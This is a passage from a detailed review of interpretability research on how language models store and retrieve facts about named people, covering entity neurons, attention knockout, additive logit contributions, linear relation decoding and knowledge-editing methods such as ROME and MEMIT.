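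The score also limits what kind of neuron the search can find. If a neuron tracked what Trump believes at a given point in a story, its activation would vary from one prompt to the next, so it would rank low. Entity cells are therefore good candidates for the index to a record, but we can't tell from their existence whether the network also models the person's mind.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top cell was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. These layers contain only 21% of the model's neurons, so the ranking is not random. They are also at about the same relative depth as the layers that Pythia uses to look up athletes. The score may account for part of the concentration, though. In the first few layers, attention has mixed little information from words such as "origin" or "role" into the vector at the name, so activations there should vary less between prompts.

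### Suppressing and activating a cell

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model uses a candidate cell by multiplying the cell's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. They scored recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is roughly how the model does when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. Multiplying the activation of the Obama cell (neuron 10941 in layer 2) by −3 reduced recall about Obama from 1 to 0.123. Recall about Trump stayed at 0.996, and the model could still write fluent text.

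Of the 200 candidate cells, 131 passed this test, meaning that suppressing them substantially reduced recall about their own entity without disrupting the model. Candidates for people passed less often (26 of 48, or 54%) than candidates for all other categories combined (105 of 152, or 69%). The candidates for George W. Bush, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali were among those that failed.

A factor of −3 makes a neuron add the opposite of its usual output at three times the usual strength, while a factor of 0 would only switch it off. The result shows that the direction in which the Obama cell writes matters for facts about Obama, but the model might still perform reasonably well if the cell were silent.

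Yona and colleagues also tested whether the model could recall facts without seeing the name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave that position an average entity's activations, and then activated one cell. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely predictions. They tested the 109 questions that the model answered correctly when it saw the real name. Activating the correct entity's cell recovered 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell and 1.8% for the average activations alone. Using the five highest-ranked cells instead of one helped with only one more entity.

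A single neuron can therefore be enough to make Qwen2.5-7B answer as if the question had named Obama. But the 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the usual difference between that entity and the average one. They acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with one fixed strength.

Chat training hardly changed the cells. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the effects were weaker, and the comparison of Obama with Trump gave noisy results. The method worked less well still in other model families:

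| Model | Cells that pass the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities among these whose facts activation brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The last column counts an entity only if its cells restored at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and did clearly better than the controls. Suppressing the Obama cell also reduced recall about Trump, even in OLMo, the best of the other families.

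### A person, or part of a name?

A neuron that responds consistently to "Barack Obama" might identify the man, or it might only detect the word "Obama". Yona and colleagues tested this by writing names in different ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. The FBI's acronym and full name led to one neuron, and the name of Paris in several languages and scripts led to another, so these two neurons can't depend on a single string of tokens.

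But the FBI and Paris are not people. Several ways of writing "Barack Obama" would also activate a neuron that responds only to his surname. "Michelle Obama" would be a stricter test, because it ends with the same word but names someone else.

Some of the top cells seem to be neurons for the final word of a name, or for a place, rather than for the whole name. Helen of Troy has the same top cell as Troy, the football club Atlético de Madrid has the same one as Madrid, and the Empire of Japan has the same one as Japan. In all three pairs, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers measured activations at the last token.

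The suppression test revealed this mistake for Helen. The shared neuron passed for Troy but failed for Helen, so the model evidently doesn't depend on it for facts about her. The test didn't separate the other two pairs. The Madrid neuron passed for both the city and the club, perhaps because recalling some facts about Atlético depends on knowing that it is from Madrid. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is specific to one entity.

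Some of the 26 successful cells for people are also hard to interpret because they are for names that millions of people share, such as "David", "Jacob", "Paul" and "Peter". The cell for "Paul" may stand for the apostle, or just for a common first name. The cells for full names such as Bertrand Russell and Edgar Allan Poe are better evidence that a neuron can identify a person. The best evidence would come from comparing each of these people with others who have the same surname.

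### How one neuron can give access to many

A single neuron can identify a person even if the facts about that person are spread across the network, so the results from Pythia and Qwen need not conflict. Suppose the Obama cell adds a direction meaning "this is Barack Obama" to the vector at his name. Neurons in several later layers could respond to that direction, some adding his spouse and others his party or birthplace. Suppressing the Obama cell would then impair recall of all these facts, while suppressing a later neuron might slightly weaken recall of just one. Yona and colleagues favour this interpretation and describe entity cells as access points to facts that the network stores elsewhere.

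Their experiments don't rule out the alternative that the cell's own output already contains many of the facts, as the key-value account of MLP layers allows. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by activating the Obama cell and then freezing the MLP layers above it. If the model still named Michelle, the cell's output probably contained her name already.

Even with this distinction between access and storage, Pythia and Qwen seem to differ. An access point for Michael Jordan should have affected all nine facts that the Google DeepMind team tested, but the team found no such pattern. They examined only layers 2 to 6, but an access point in the first two layers is unlikely. Pythia's MLP in layer 0 processes each token separately, so it cannot combine "Michael" with "Jordan", and removing the MLP in layer 1 hardly affected the sport answers. The difference may be partly due to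 the interventions, since setting a neuron to its average is much milder than reversing and tripling its output. Fame may also matter, because Yona and colleagues chose some of the best-known people in the world, whereas many of the 1,500 athletes were presumably much less famous.

The models probably differ as well. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons. Their "John" example comes from the same Llama model in which Yona and colleagues found that activation rarely brought facts back, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data may help explain why single neurons work so much better in Qwen. Size can't explain it, since the Llama and Mistral models are about as large.

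### Neurons for people in research from late 2026

Recent work defending individual neurons offers only a little evidence about named people. Cammarata mentions a "Trump neuron", whose weaker activations also respond to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. In his account, a neuron starts with one role and then takes on related ones. If that is right, suppressing such a neuron could also affect what a model recalls about Trump's family and associates, so comparing Trump with Obama would be too easy a test of whether the neuron is specific to Trump. Someone close to Trump would be a better control.

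Cammarata's experiments on an image model also suggest why some networks might have neurons for individuals and others only for groups. In smaller versions of the model, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Similarly, a larger network might have neurons for individual players where Pythia has one for baseball. Nobody has shown this for people, and the comparison of Qwen with Llama and Mistral shows that size is at most part of the explanation.

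Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. One neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If the method also works for neurons that respond to people, it could help distinguish a neuron for Obama from one for his surname or for presidents in general. But describing when a neuron is active isn't enough. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron adds the word "John" to the output, but its automated description doesn't mention John.

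Other researchers doubt that neurons are as easy to understand as Cammarata believes. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) shows why finding a neuron for a person explains only a small part of recall. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep active per token to keep the rise in its prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A large model may well have a neuron for Trump, but it still needs many others to predict the next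 word about him.

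## How an attribute travels from the name to the answer

After identifying Obama, the network still has to produce the one fact requested. In "The spouse of Barack Obama is", the information about him is at "Obama", but the network has to produce the answer at "is". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations*, the 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, describes the three stages of the usual account: *subject enrichment* at the last subject token, the arrival of the relation at the final position, and *attribute extraction* by later attention heads.

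### Blocking the routes between positions

Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues tested these stages by cutting particular connections, a method they call *attention knockout*. An attention head at position $r$ gives each position $c$ a weight:

$$A_{rc} = \frac{\exp(s_{rc} + M_{rc})}{\sum_{j \le r} \exp(s_{rj} + M_{rj})}$$

Here $s_{rc}$ is a score for how well the key at position $c$ matches the head's query at position $r$, and $M_{rc}$ is normally 0. Setting $M_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ makes the attention weight zero, so nothing passes directly from $c$ to $r$ in that layer. Information blocked in one layer could still pass in the next, so the researchers blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

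Cutting the final position off from the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to arrive before information about the person. The name's effect appeared in the same layers whether the name came at the start of the prompt or later.

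Of the name's tokens, the last mattered most. GPT-2 XL usually still gave the answer when the final position could attend to the last token of the name but to no other part of it. When the only name token it could attend to was an earlier one, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100%.

Part of the 60% has nothing to do with the person. Blocking the first token of a prompt does a lot of damage whatever that token is, and many of the prompts begin with the name. When the researchers left the first token accessible, blocking the rest of the name lowered the probability by at most 40%. The first token plausibly matters because heads with nothing to contribute put most of their weight on it. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking that token forces these heads to bring in information from other words.

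### Many attributes that nobody asked for

Geva and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see what the vector at a name contains. This method converts a vector from a middle layer into a ranking of the vocabulary, as if the vector had come from the last layer. In GPT-J, the top tokens for the American football player Joe Montana included "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector evidently contains loose associations as well as facts.

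The researchers measured this richness with the *attributes rate*. For each subject $s$, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words, which left a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of about 1,100 tokens. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest, then

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{A}_s|}{50}$$

Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would score about 2%. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions. The average of the name's token vectors before the first layer scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

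Most of the enrichment came from MLP layers. Zeroing the outputs of ten neighbouring early MLP layers at the name cut the rate in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate counts any word that appears near the subject in Wikipedia, so it measures relatedness, not accuracy. It is still a useful baseline for anyone looking for signs of a simulated mind. A model that only has to say where Joe Montana was born may also have "quarterback" and "retired" active at his name. If researchers found Obama's religion, career and opinions all active at his name while a model wrote about him, ordinary recall would be enough to explain it.

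### Moving one attribute to the final position

Geva and colleagues then checked whether attention carries the attribute itself. They applied the logit lens to what each attention layer added at the final position and counted an *extraction event* whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. The table shows how often at least one layer produced such an event.

| What the final position could attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
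|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the name | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the name and itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

MLP layers at the final position produced the answer this way less often, for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

Attention does more than copy the strongest association. When GPT-2 XL extracted an attribute, the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, but it ranked first in what attention added to the final position. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers made the attention layers use the name's vectors from early layers, extraction happened up to 50% less often.

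Some of the associations are in the attention heads' own weights. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights directly linked a token of the subject to the answer. For example, one head links the end of baseball player Barry Zito's surname to "pitcher".

Other links look like the shortcuts that let a model guess from a name. One head in GPT-2 XL connects "Sven" with "Swedish", "oglu" with "Turkish" and "Hiro" with "Japanese". Another head links "van", in the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Amsterdam". The researchers selected their prompts by the same procedure as Meng and colleagues, whose dataset includes many answers that the model could have guessed, so some of the extraction events are probably guesses. The three stages describe how these models answer the prompts, but the percentages are not clean measurements of recall.

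### Adding up partial answers

On this account, the relation acts as a query that picks out one attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia 2.8B does much of this selection by addition. Several components each raise the logits of many words, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit because more of the components raise it.

Their method, *direct logit attribution*, uses the fact that the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs. If $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score token $t$, a component with output $m$ contributes about $u_t \cdot m$ to that token's logit, apart from some rescaling. A head's output is also a sum over the positions it attends to, so the researchers could separate what a head takes from the name from what it takes from the relation words. They found four sources:

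- **Subject heads** attend to the name and raise facts about the person, often whatever the question is.
- **Relation heads** attend to words such as "plays the sport of" and raise many sports, without favouring the right one.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and combine the two effects.
- **MLP layers** at the final position raise many answers of the right kind, again without favouring the right one.

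The following example uses invented logits for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

| Source | basketball | Chicago | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads, from the name | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed heads, from the relation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **3** | **3** |

Basketball ties with another word in each row, but it has the highest total. If these were the only three words in the vocabulary, its probability would be $e^6/(e^6 + e^3 + e^3)$, or about 91%.

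The example also suggests how a model might guess when it has no facts about a person. Without the contributions from the name, basketball and tennis tie at 3 and Chicago gets 0. The model would name a sport without any information about which one is right.

Traces of this process appear in Pythia's predictions. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "football" came first, "golf" third and "quarterback" fifth. Gisele Bündchen, Brady's wife at the time, came 35th among about 50,000 tokens, although the prompt did not concern his marriage. When the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from, a subject head still raised "basketball". A different head, which supplies countries, raised "Jordan" and "Nile", presumably because of his surname.

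Across 106 prompts about ten relations, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that pushed against the answer. The balance varied by relation. For sports, removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the model's prediction error by 17%, compared with 483% for the MLP layers. For the countries of landmarks, the increases were 250% and 207%.

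Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases in which the question clearly determined how strongly a subject head attended to the name, all involving countries. This seems to conflict with the idea that a query extracts one attribute, but the results may be compatible because Geva and colleagues measured the output of whole attention layers. If a subject head and a relation head are in the same layer, their sum can rank the right answer first even if neither head would do so alone.

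The additive account is most convincing for questions with a limited set of common answers, such as sports and countries, and the researchers chose such questions deliberately. It is less clear how it would work for questions about spouses. A relation head can plausibly raise the score of every major sport, but there are far more possible names for a husband or wife.

### Reading out an attribute with one matrix

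If enrichment has already put an attribute into the name's vector, reading it out may require very little computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single matrix for each relation could replace all the later computation. For a relation $r$, their approximation is

$$F_r(s) \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

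Here $s$ is the vector at the last subject token in some middle layer, and $F_r(s)$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. For each of eight examples, the researchers measured how much each entry of the final vector changes when an entry of $s$ changes slightly. $W_r$ is the average of the eight resulting tables of slopes. The vector $b_r$ is the average of what remains of $F_r(s)$ after subtracting each example's table times its $s$, and the number $\beta$ (2.25 for GPT-J) corrects for slopes that are too small. $W_r$ comes from the model's own computation, unlike the probes that Ravfogel and colleagues used, which learn to predict correct answers.

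The researchers tested the formula on 47 relations in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, it predicted the same first token as the model for most subjects. It matched the model for about 78% of athletes' sports but only about 41% of people's occupations. It did much worse when applied to the name's token vectors before the first layer than when applied to the enriched vector.

The formula failed almost completely for the chief executives of companies. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers for more than 6% of them. In general, the formula fit worst when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode them all linearly. If so, (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama) is probably one of the harder facts to read out this way.

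They also ran the formula in reverse to change an answer. Suppose $o$ is the final vector for "trumpet" when the prompt is about Miles Davis, and $o'$ is the one for "guitar" when it is about the singer Cat Stevens. The change to make at Davis's name is

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice, the researchers used only the strongest directions of $W_r$, because inverting the weak ones mostly adds noise. After this edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across relations, although they had chosen the layer and the number of directions that worked best for each relation.

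The choice of layer also affects which stored facts about a person a researcher can find. For athletes' sports, the formula worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, then quickly got worse. It did not decline this way when the sport came immediately after the name, without "plays the sport of" in between. This suggests that the late layers at a name mainly prepare the next word, so a researcher who examines only those layers may miss facts that were readable in earlier ones.

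Where the formula works, the same matrix serves every person, and only the vector $s$ contains information about the individual. Nothing in this last step resembles reasoning from a person's point of view. But when the formula fails, that doesn't show that the model is reasoning this way. The formula also fails for GPT-J's recall of companies' chief executives, which doesn't require simulating a mind. A statement about a person that the formula doesn't fit may be an ordinary fact with too many possible answers.

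### The relation takes effect before the subject

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order of the stages in four newer models. One experiment takes a prompt asking for the capital of France and replaces the vector at its final position with one from a prompt about the language of Japan. If the model still answers "Paris", the replacement had no effect. "French" means the relation has changed but the country hasn't, and "Japanese" means the model has taken over the other prompt's whole answer. In all four models, answers like "French" dominated after replacements in the middle layers, and answers like "Japanese" dominated after replacements in the late layers.

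Simpler experiments, which changed either the relation or the subject, showed the layer at which each begins to determine the answer. The table gives the first layer where replacing the final vector changed more than 40% of answers and did so again at the next layer tested. Agarwal tested every second layer.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes control | Subject takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
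| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap is less reliable. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it shrinks from 12 layers to 4 at a threshold of 50%.

In early layers, the network has information about the subject at the subject's own position. Replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" in these layers changed 90% to 100% of answers, while replacing the vector at the final position changed about 2.4%. In late layers, replacing the country's vector changed 2% to 4% of answers, while replacing the final vector changed 88% to 97%. As with any early patch, the early-layer result doesn't show that the vector at "Japan" already contains "Tokyo".

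These prompts covered capitals, languages, past tenses, plurals, opposites and chemical symbols, but none was about a person. The order therefore seems to be a general feature of how such models apply a relation to an input. If the relation also takes effect before the person when a model is asked what Obama believes, that alone would not suggest that the model is reasoning about his mind.

The model can also copy the subject's name to the final position and look up the attribute there. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found this in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, two late attention heads copied "France" to the final position. The MLP in the second-to-last layer then moved the vector there away from "France" and towards "Paris". One of the two heads could also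 turn some countries directly into their capitals, so the model combined both strategies. This adds to the evidence from Hochman and colleagues that a model can have more than one way to retrieve the same fact.

### Late layers that suppress the right answer

The model can still make the right attribute less likely after it has reached the final position. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found that the probability of the right capital rose until the second-to-last layer and dropped sharply in the last one. Many heads in the last layer contributed to the drop by attending to the first token of the prompt and adding very common tokens such as "the" and "and". The last MLP then added to the drop by pushing the vector towards an average of the vocabulary, weighted by how often each token appears in ordinary text.

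The researchers reversed both effects by preventing the heads from attending to the first token and subtracting the MLP's push towards common words. This raised the average probability of the right capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. They suggest that the last layer lowers the model's confidence because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. This suppression happens after extraction, whereas the unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues found weakens extraction itself.

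Some of the hedging is reasonable, since a capital isn't the only good way to continue the sentence. GPT-2 small often predicted "not" after "The capital of France is", and it predicted "located" after "France's capital is". The drop in the last layer was smaller when the prompt began with one or two examples of countries and their capitals. A low probability for "Michelle" may therefore mean that the model is predicting a different kind of sentence. It doesn't prove that the fact is missing or never reached the final position.

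### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

The routes described so far carry facts from the weights, but a prompt can also supply an answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made the two conflict. For example, they told language models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals.

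Pythia 1.4B gave the stored answer 43% of the time and the prompt's answer 26% of the time. It gave the stored answer more often when the country was common in its training text. It gave the prompt's false capital less often when that city was common in the training text, so it repeated Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave the stored answer more often.

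One attention head in layer 15 had a large influence on this competition. The researchers multiplied its output by −0.7, which reverses it and makes it somewhat weaker. Pythia 1.4B then gave the prompt's answer 86.2% of the time and the stored answer 4% of the time. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising the share of stored answers only to 50%.

This head's weights mostly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to a wider range of facts, the model gave fewer stored answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither. The head is therefore not a general switch between memory and prompt, and there is no reason to expect it to control which one a model answers from when a prompt gives Obama a different wife.

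A stored answer can also remain readable inside the network when the prompt leads the model to give a different one. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with an *attribute lens*, which applies the matrix for a relation to a vector inside the network and converts the result into words. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a false statement, such as one naming Oslo as the capital of England. The true answer was the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. At the last mention of the subject, however, the attribute lens ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and among the top three 71% of the time. When the prompts instead told the model to repeat the false statement exactly, the model ranked the true answer first 3% of the time, compared with 63% for the attribute lens.

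A network can therefore hold two conflicting answers about the same subject during plain recall. In the story about Obama's glasses, finding both locations in the network would not be enough to show that it models his mind. Researchers would also have to show that the network treats one of them as what he believes.

### How well the evidence covers newer models and people

Most of these results come from models that were already small or old when the researchers studied them:

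| Finding | Models tested | Released | Prompts about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages of recall | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 2019–2021 | Yes, among others |
| Additive extraction | Pythia 2.8B, with shorter checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models | 2019–2023 | Yes, among others |
| Linear readout | GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-13B | 2019–2023 | Yes, among others |
| Relation before subject | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 | 2023–2024 | No |
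| Suppression in the last layer | Three GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B, Llama 2 7B | 2019–2023 | No |
| Stored fact against prompt | GPT-2 and Pythia models up to 2.8B | 2019–2023 | No, in the main test |

Evidence from newer models is strongest for the order in which the relation and the subject take effect, because Agarwal confirmed it with a method other than attention knockout. Support for the first stage is more mixed because the role of early attention is disputed in the Qwen models that Choe and colleagues tested. The explanation of the last MLP's role in suppression rests on GPT-2 models alone, because Lv and colleagues lacked word frequencies for the other models' training text.

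The details of the additive account may depend on model size. In Pythia 2.8B, relation heads raise much the same list of sports for every athlete. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The head attended only to the relation words, but earlier layers had already copied information about the athlete to those words. When the researchers blocked that transfer, the head raised the same sports for everyone. In larger models, facts about a person may therefore reach the answer through the words of the question, and an experiment that blocks only the direct route from the name to the final position would miss this route.

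## Testing a location by editing and rerouting

Researchers use causal tracing, attention knockout and neuron suppression to argue that a fact about a person depends on a particular part of the network. They can test such a claim by editing the weights there to see whether the fact changes, or by skipping some layers to see whether the model still gives the same answer. Both tests cast doubt on the idea that a fact has a single location, because edits often work in layers where causal tracing finds little effect, and models can usually reach the same answer through more than one set of layers.

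### What a successful edit would prove

Meng and colleagues designed ROME, which rewrites one association in a single MLP layer, partly to test their account of storage. They argued that if an inserted fact held up in other wordings and didn't change answers about other subjects, this would show a detailed understanding of how the layer stores facts. On 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after. However, ordinary training of one layer on the new answer reached 99.6%, so getting a model to produce a new answer doesn't show that the editor has found where the old one is stored.

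Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it searches for a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the name's vector $h$ after layer 8. It then works upwards from layer 3, changing the weights of each layer $\ell$ so that the layer's output at the name moves by

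$$\frac{z - h}{8 - \ell + 1}$$

The method recalculates $h$ after each step. Layer 3 covers a sixth of the gap, layer 4 covers a fifth of what remains, and so on. Each layer therefore contributes about equally.

In the example used to describe the checks, an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. The model should also answer "baseball" when a user rephrases the question, but it should still answer "basketball" for Kobe Bryant. The table shows how often GPT-J answered correctly after 10,000 edits, all of which added true facts.

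| Method | Edited fact | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

MEMIT clearly does more than teach the model to repeat one sentence, but the last column is a lenient control. The unedited model knew only 27% of the unrelated facts, so the control can't detect damage to the rest. The researchers also picked these facts at random, so the control doesn't test whether editing Jordan's sport disturbs the model's recall of his birthplace.

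### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They took the 652 facts that they had traced in GPT-J and used ROME to replace each right answer with a false one, for example by making the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They tried nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

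$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98.

Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well an edit works at a layer and how much restoring that layer's activations brings back the right answer (the tracing effect). If an edit has to replace the stored fact, it should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

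Part of the reason is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The high scores are the more important result, because they include many facts whose traces peak in layers other than the one edited.

The researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing the right answer or making it more likely. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing explained at most another 3.2%. The relationship was clearest when fine-tuning had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the name, a task that closely resembles causal tracing, but even then tracing explained only about another 3%. The main result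 also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset, but the study covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

An edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because each layer's output is added to the residual stream. Suppose that several layers together add 6 to the logit of "South Africa" as Elon Musk's birthplace, and that an edit to another layer adds 10 to the logit of "Germany" (both figures are invented). With only these two candidates, Germany would have a probability of about 98%, even though the edit removed nothing. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to, so an edit elsewhere can override what those layers add. They admit that this is puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers around damages it badly, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

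Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, made this edit to GPT-2 XL with ROME. Before the edit, "South" first reached the top of the logit lens ranking at layer 42 of 48. Afterward, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the new answer reached the output by a different route from the old one.

### Recovering the old fact after an edit

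If edits override facts without replacing them, the old answers should be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this on edits such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They trained a *mask*, a list of positions in the edited weight matrix to set to zero, to restore the original answers for 3,000 different edits while zeroing few weights. They then applied it to edits not used in training.

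After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B ranked the original answer above the new one less than 2% of the time. With the mask, they did so for 68% to 82% of unseen edits, depending on the model and the editing method, ROME or MEMIT. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer. They were never trained on the unseen facts, so they could hardly have supplied the original answers, which must have remained in the network.

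Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits work by making later attention layers respond too strongly to the edited signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the original one. The average probability of the answer was 4.5% for original facts and 87% for facts ROME had inserted. Keeping the mask in place during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

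Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, found a similar pattern using different measurements. After successful edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one.

The mask experiment doesn't show where the original facts were stored. ROME adds a change to the old weight matrix, so most of that matrix remains after the edit, and the masks leave more than 84% of the layer's weights in place. The old answer could come from the edited layer, other layers or both.

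### The critique of knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made a narrower claim about location, proposing that two to five MLP neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*, hold a given fact. To find them, they gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and added up how sensitive the answer's probability was to that activation along the way.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Both neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts, and by several measures grammar was as concentrated as facts were, so the search doesn't pick out anything special to factual knowledge.

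Switching off the neurons also changed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices, although it shifted probabilities towards the wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that isn't plural but appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns in how words occur together, which they don't consider knowledge.

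This criticism applies less directly to entity cells, because Yona and colleagues regard those as access points to facts that the network stores elsewhere.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME by using it to change GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Across larger sets of facts, ROME nearly always changed the answer to the original prompt but did much worse on reversed facts and synonyms.

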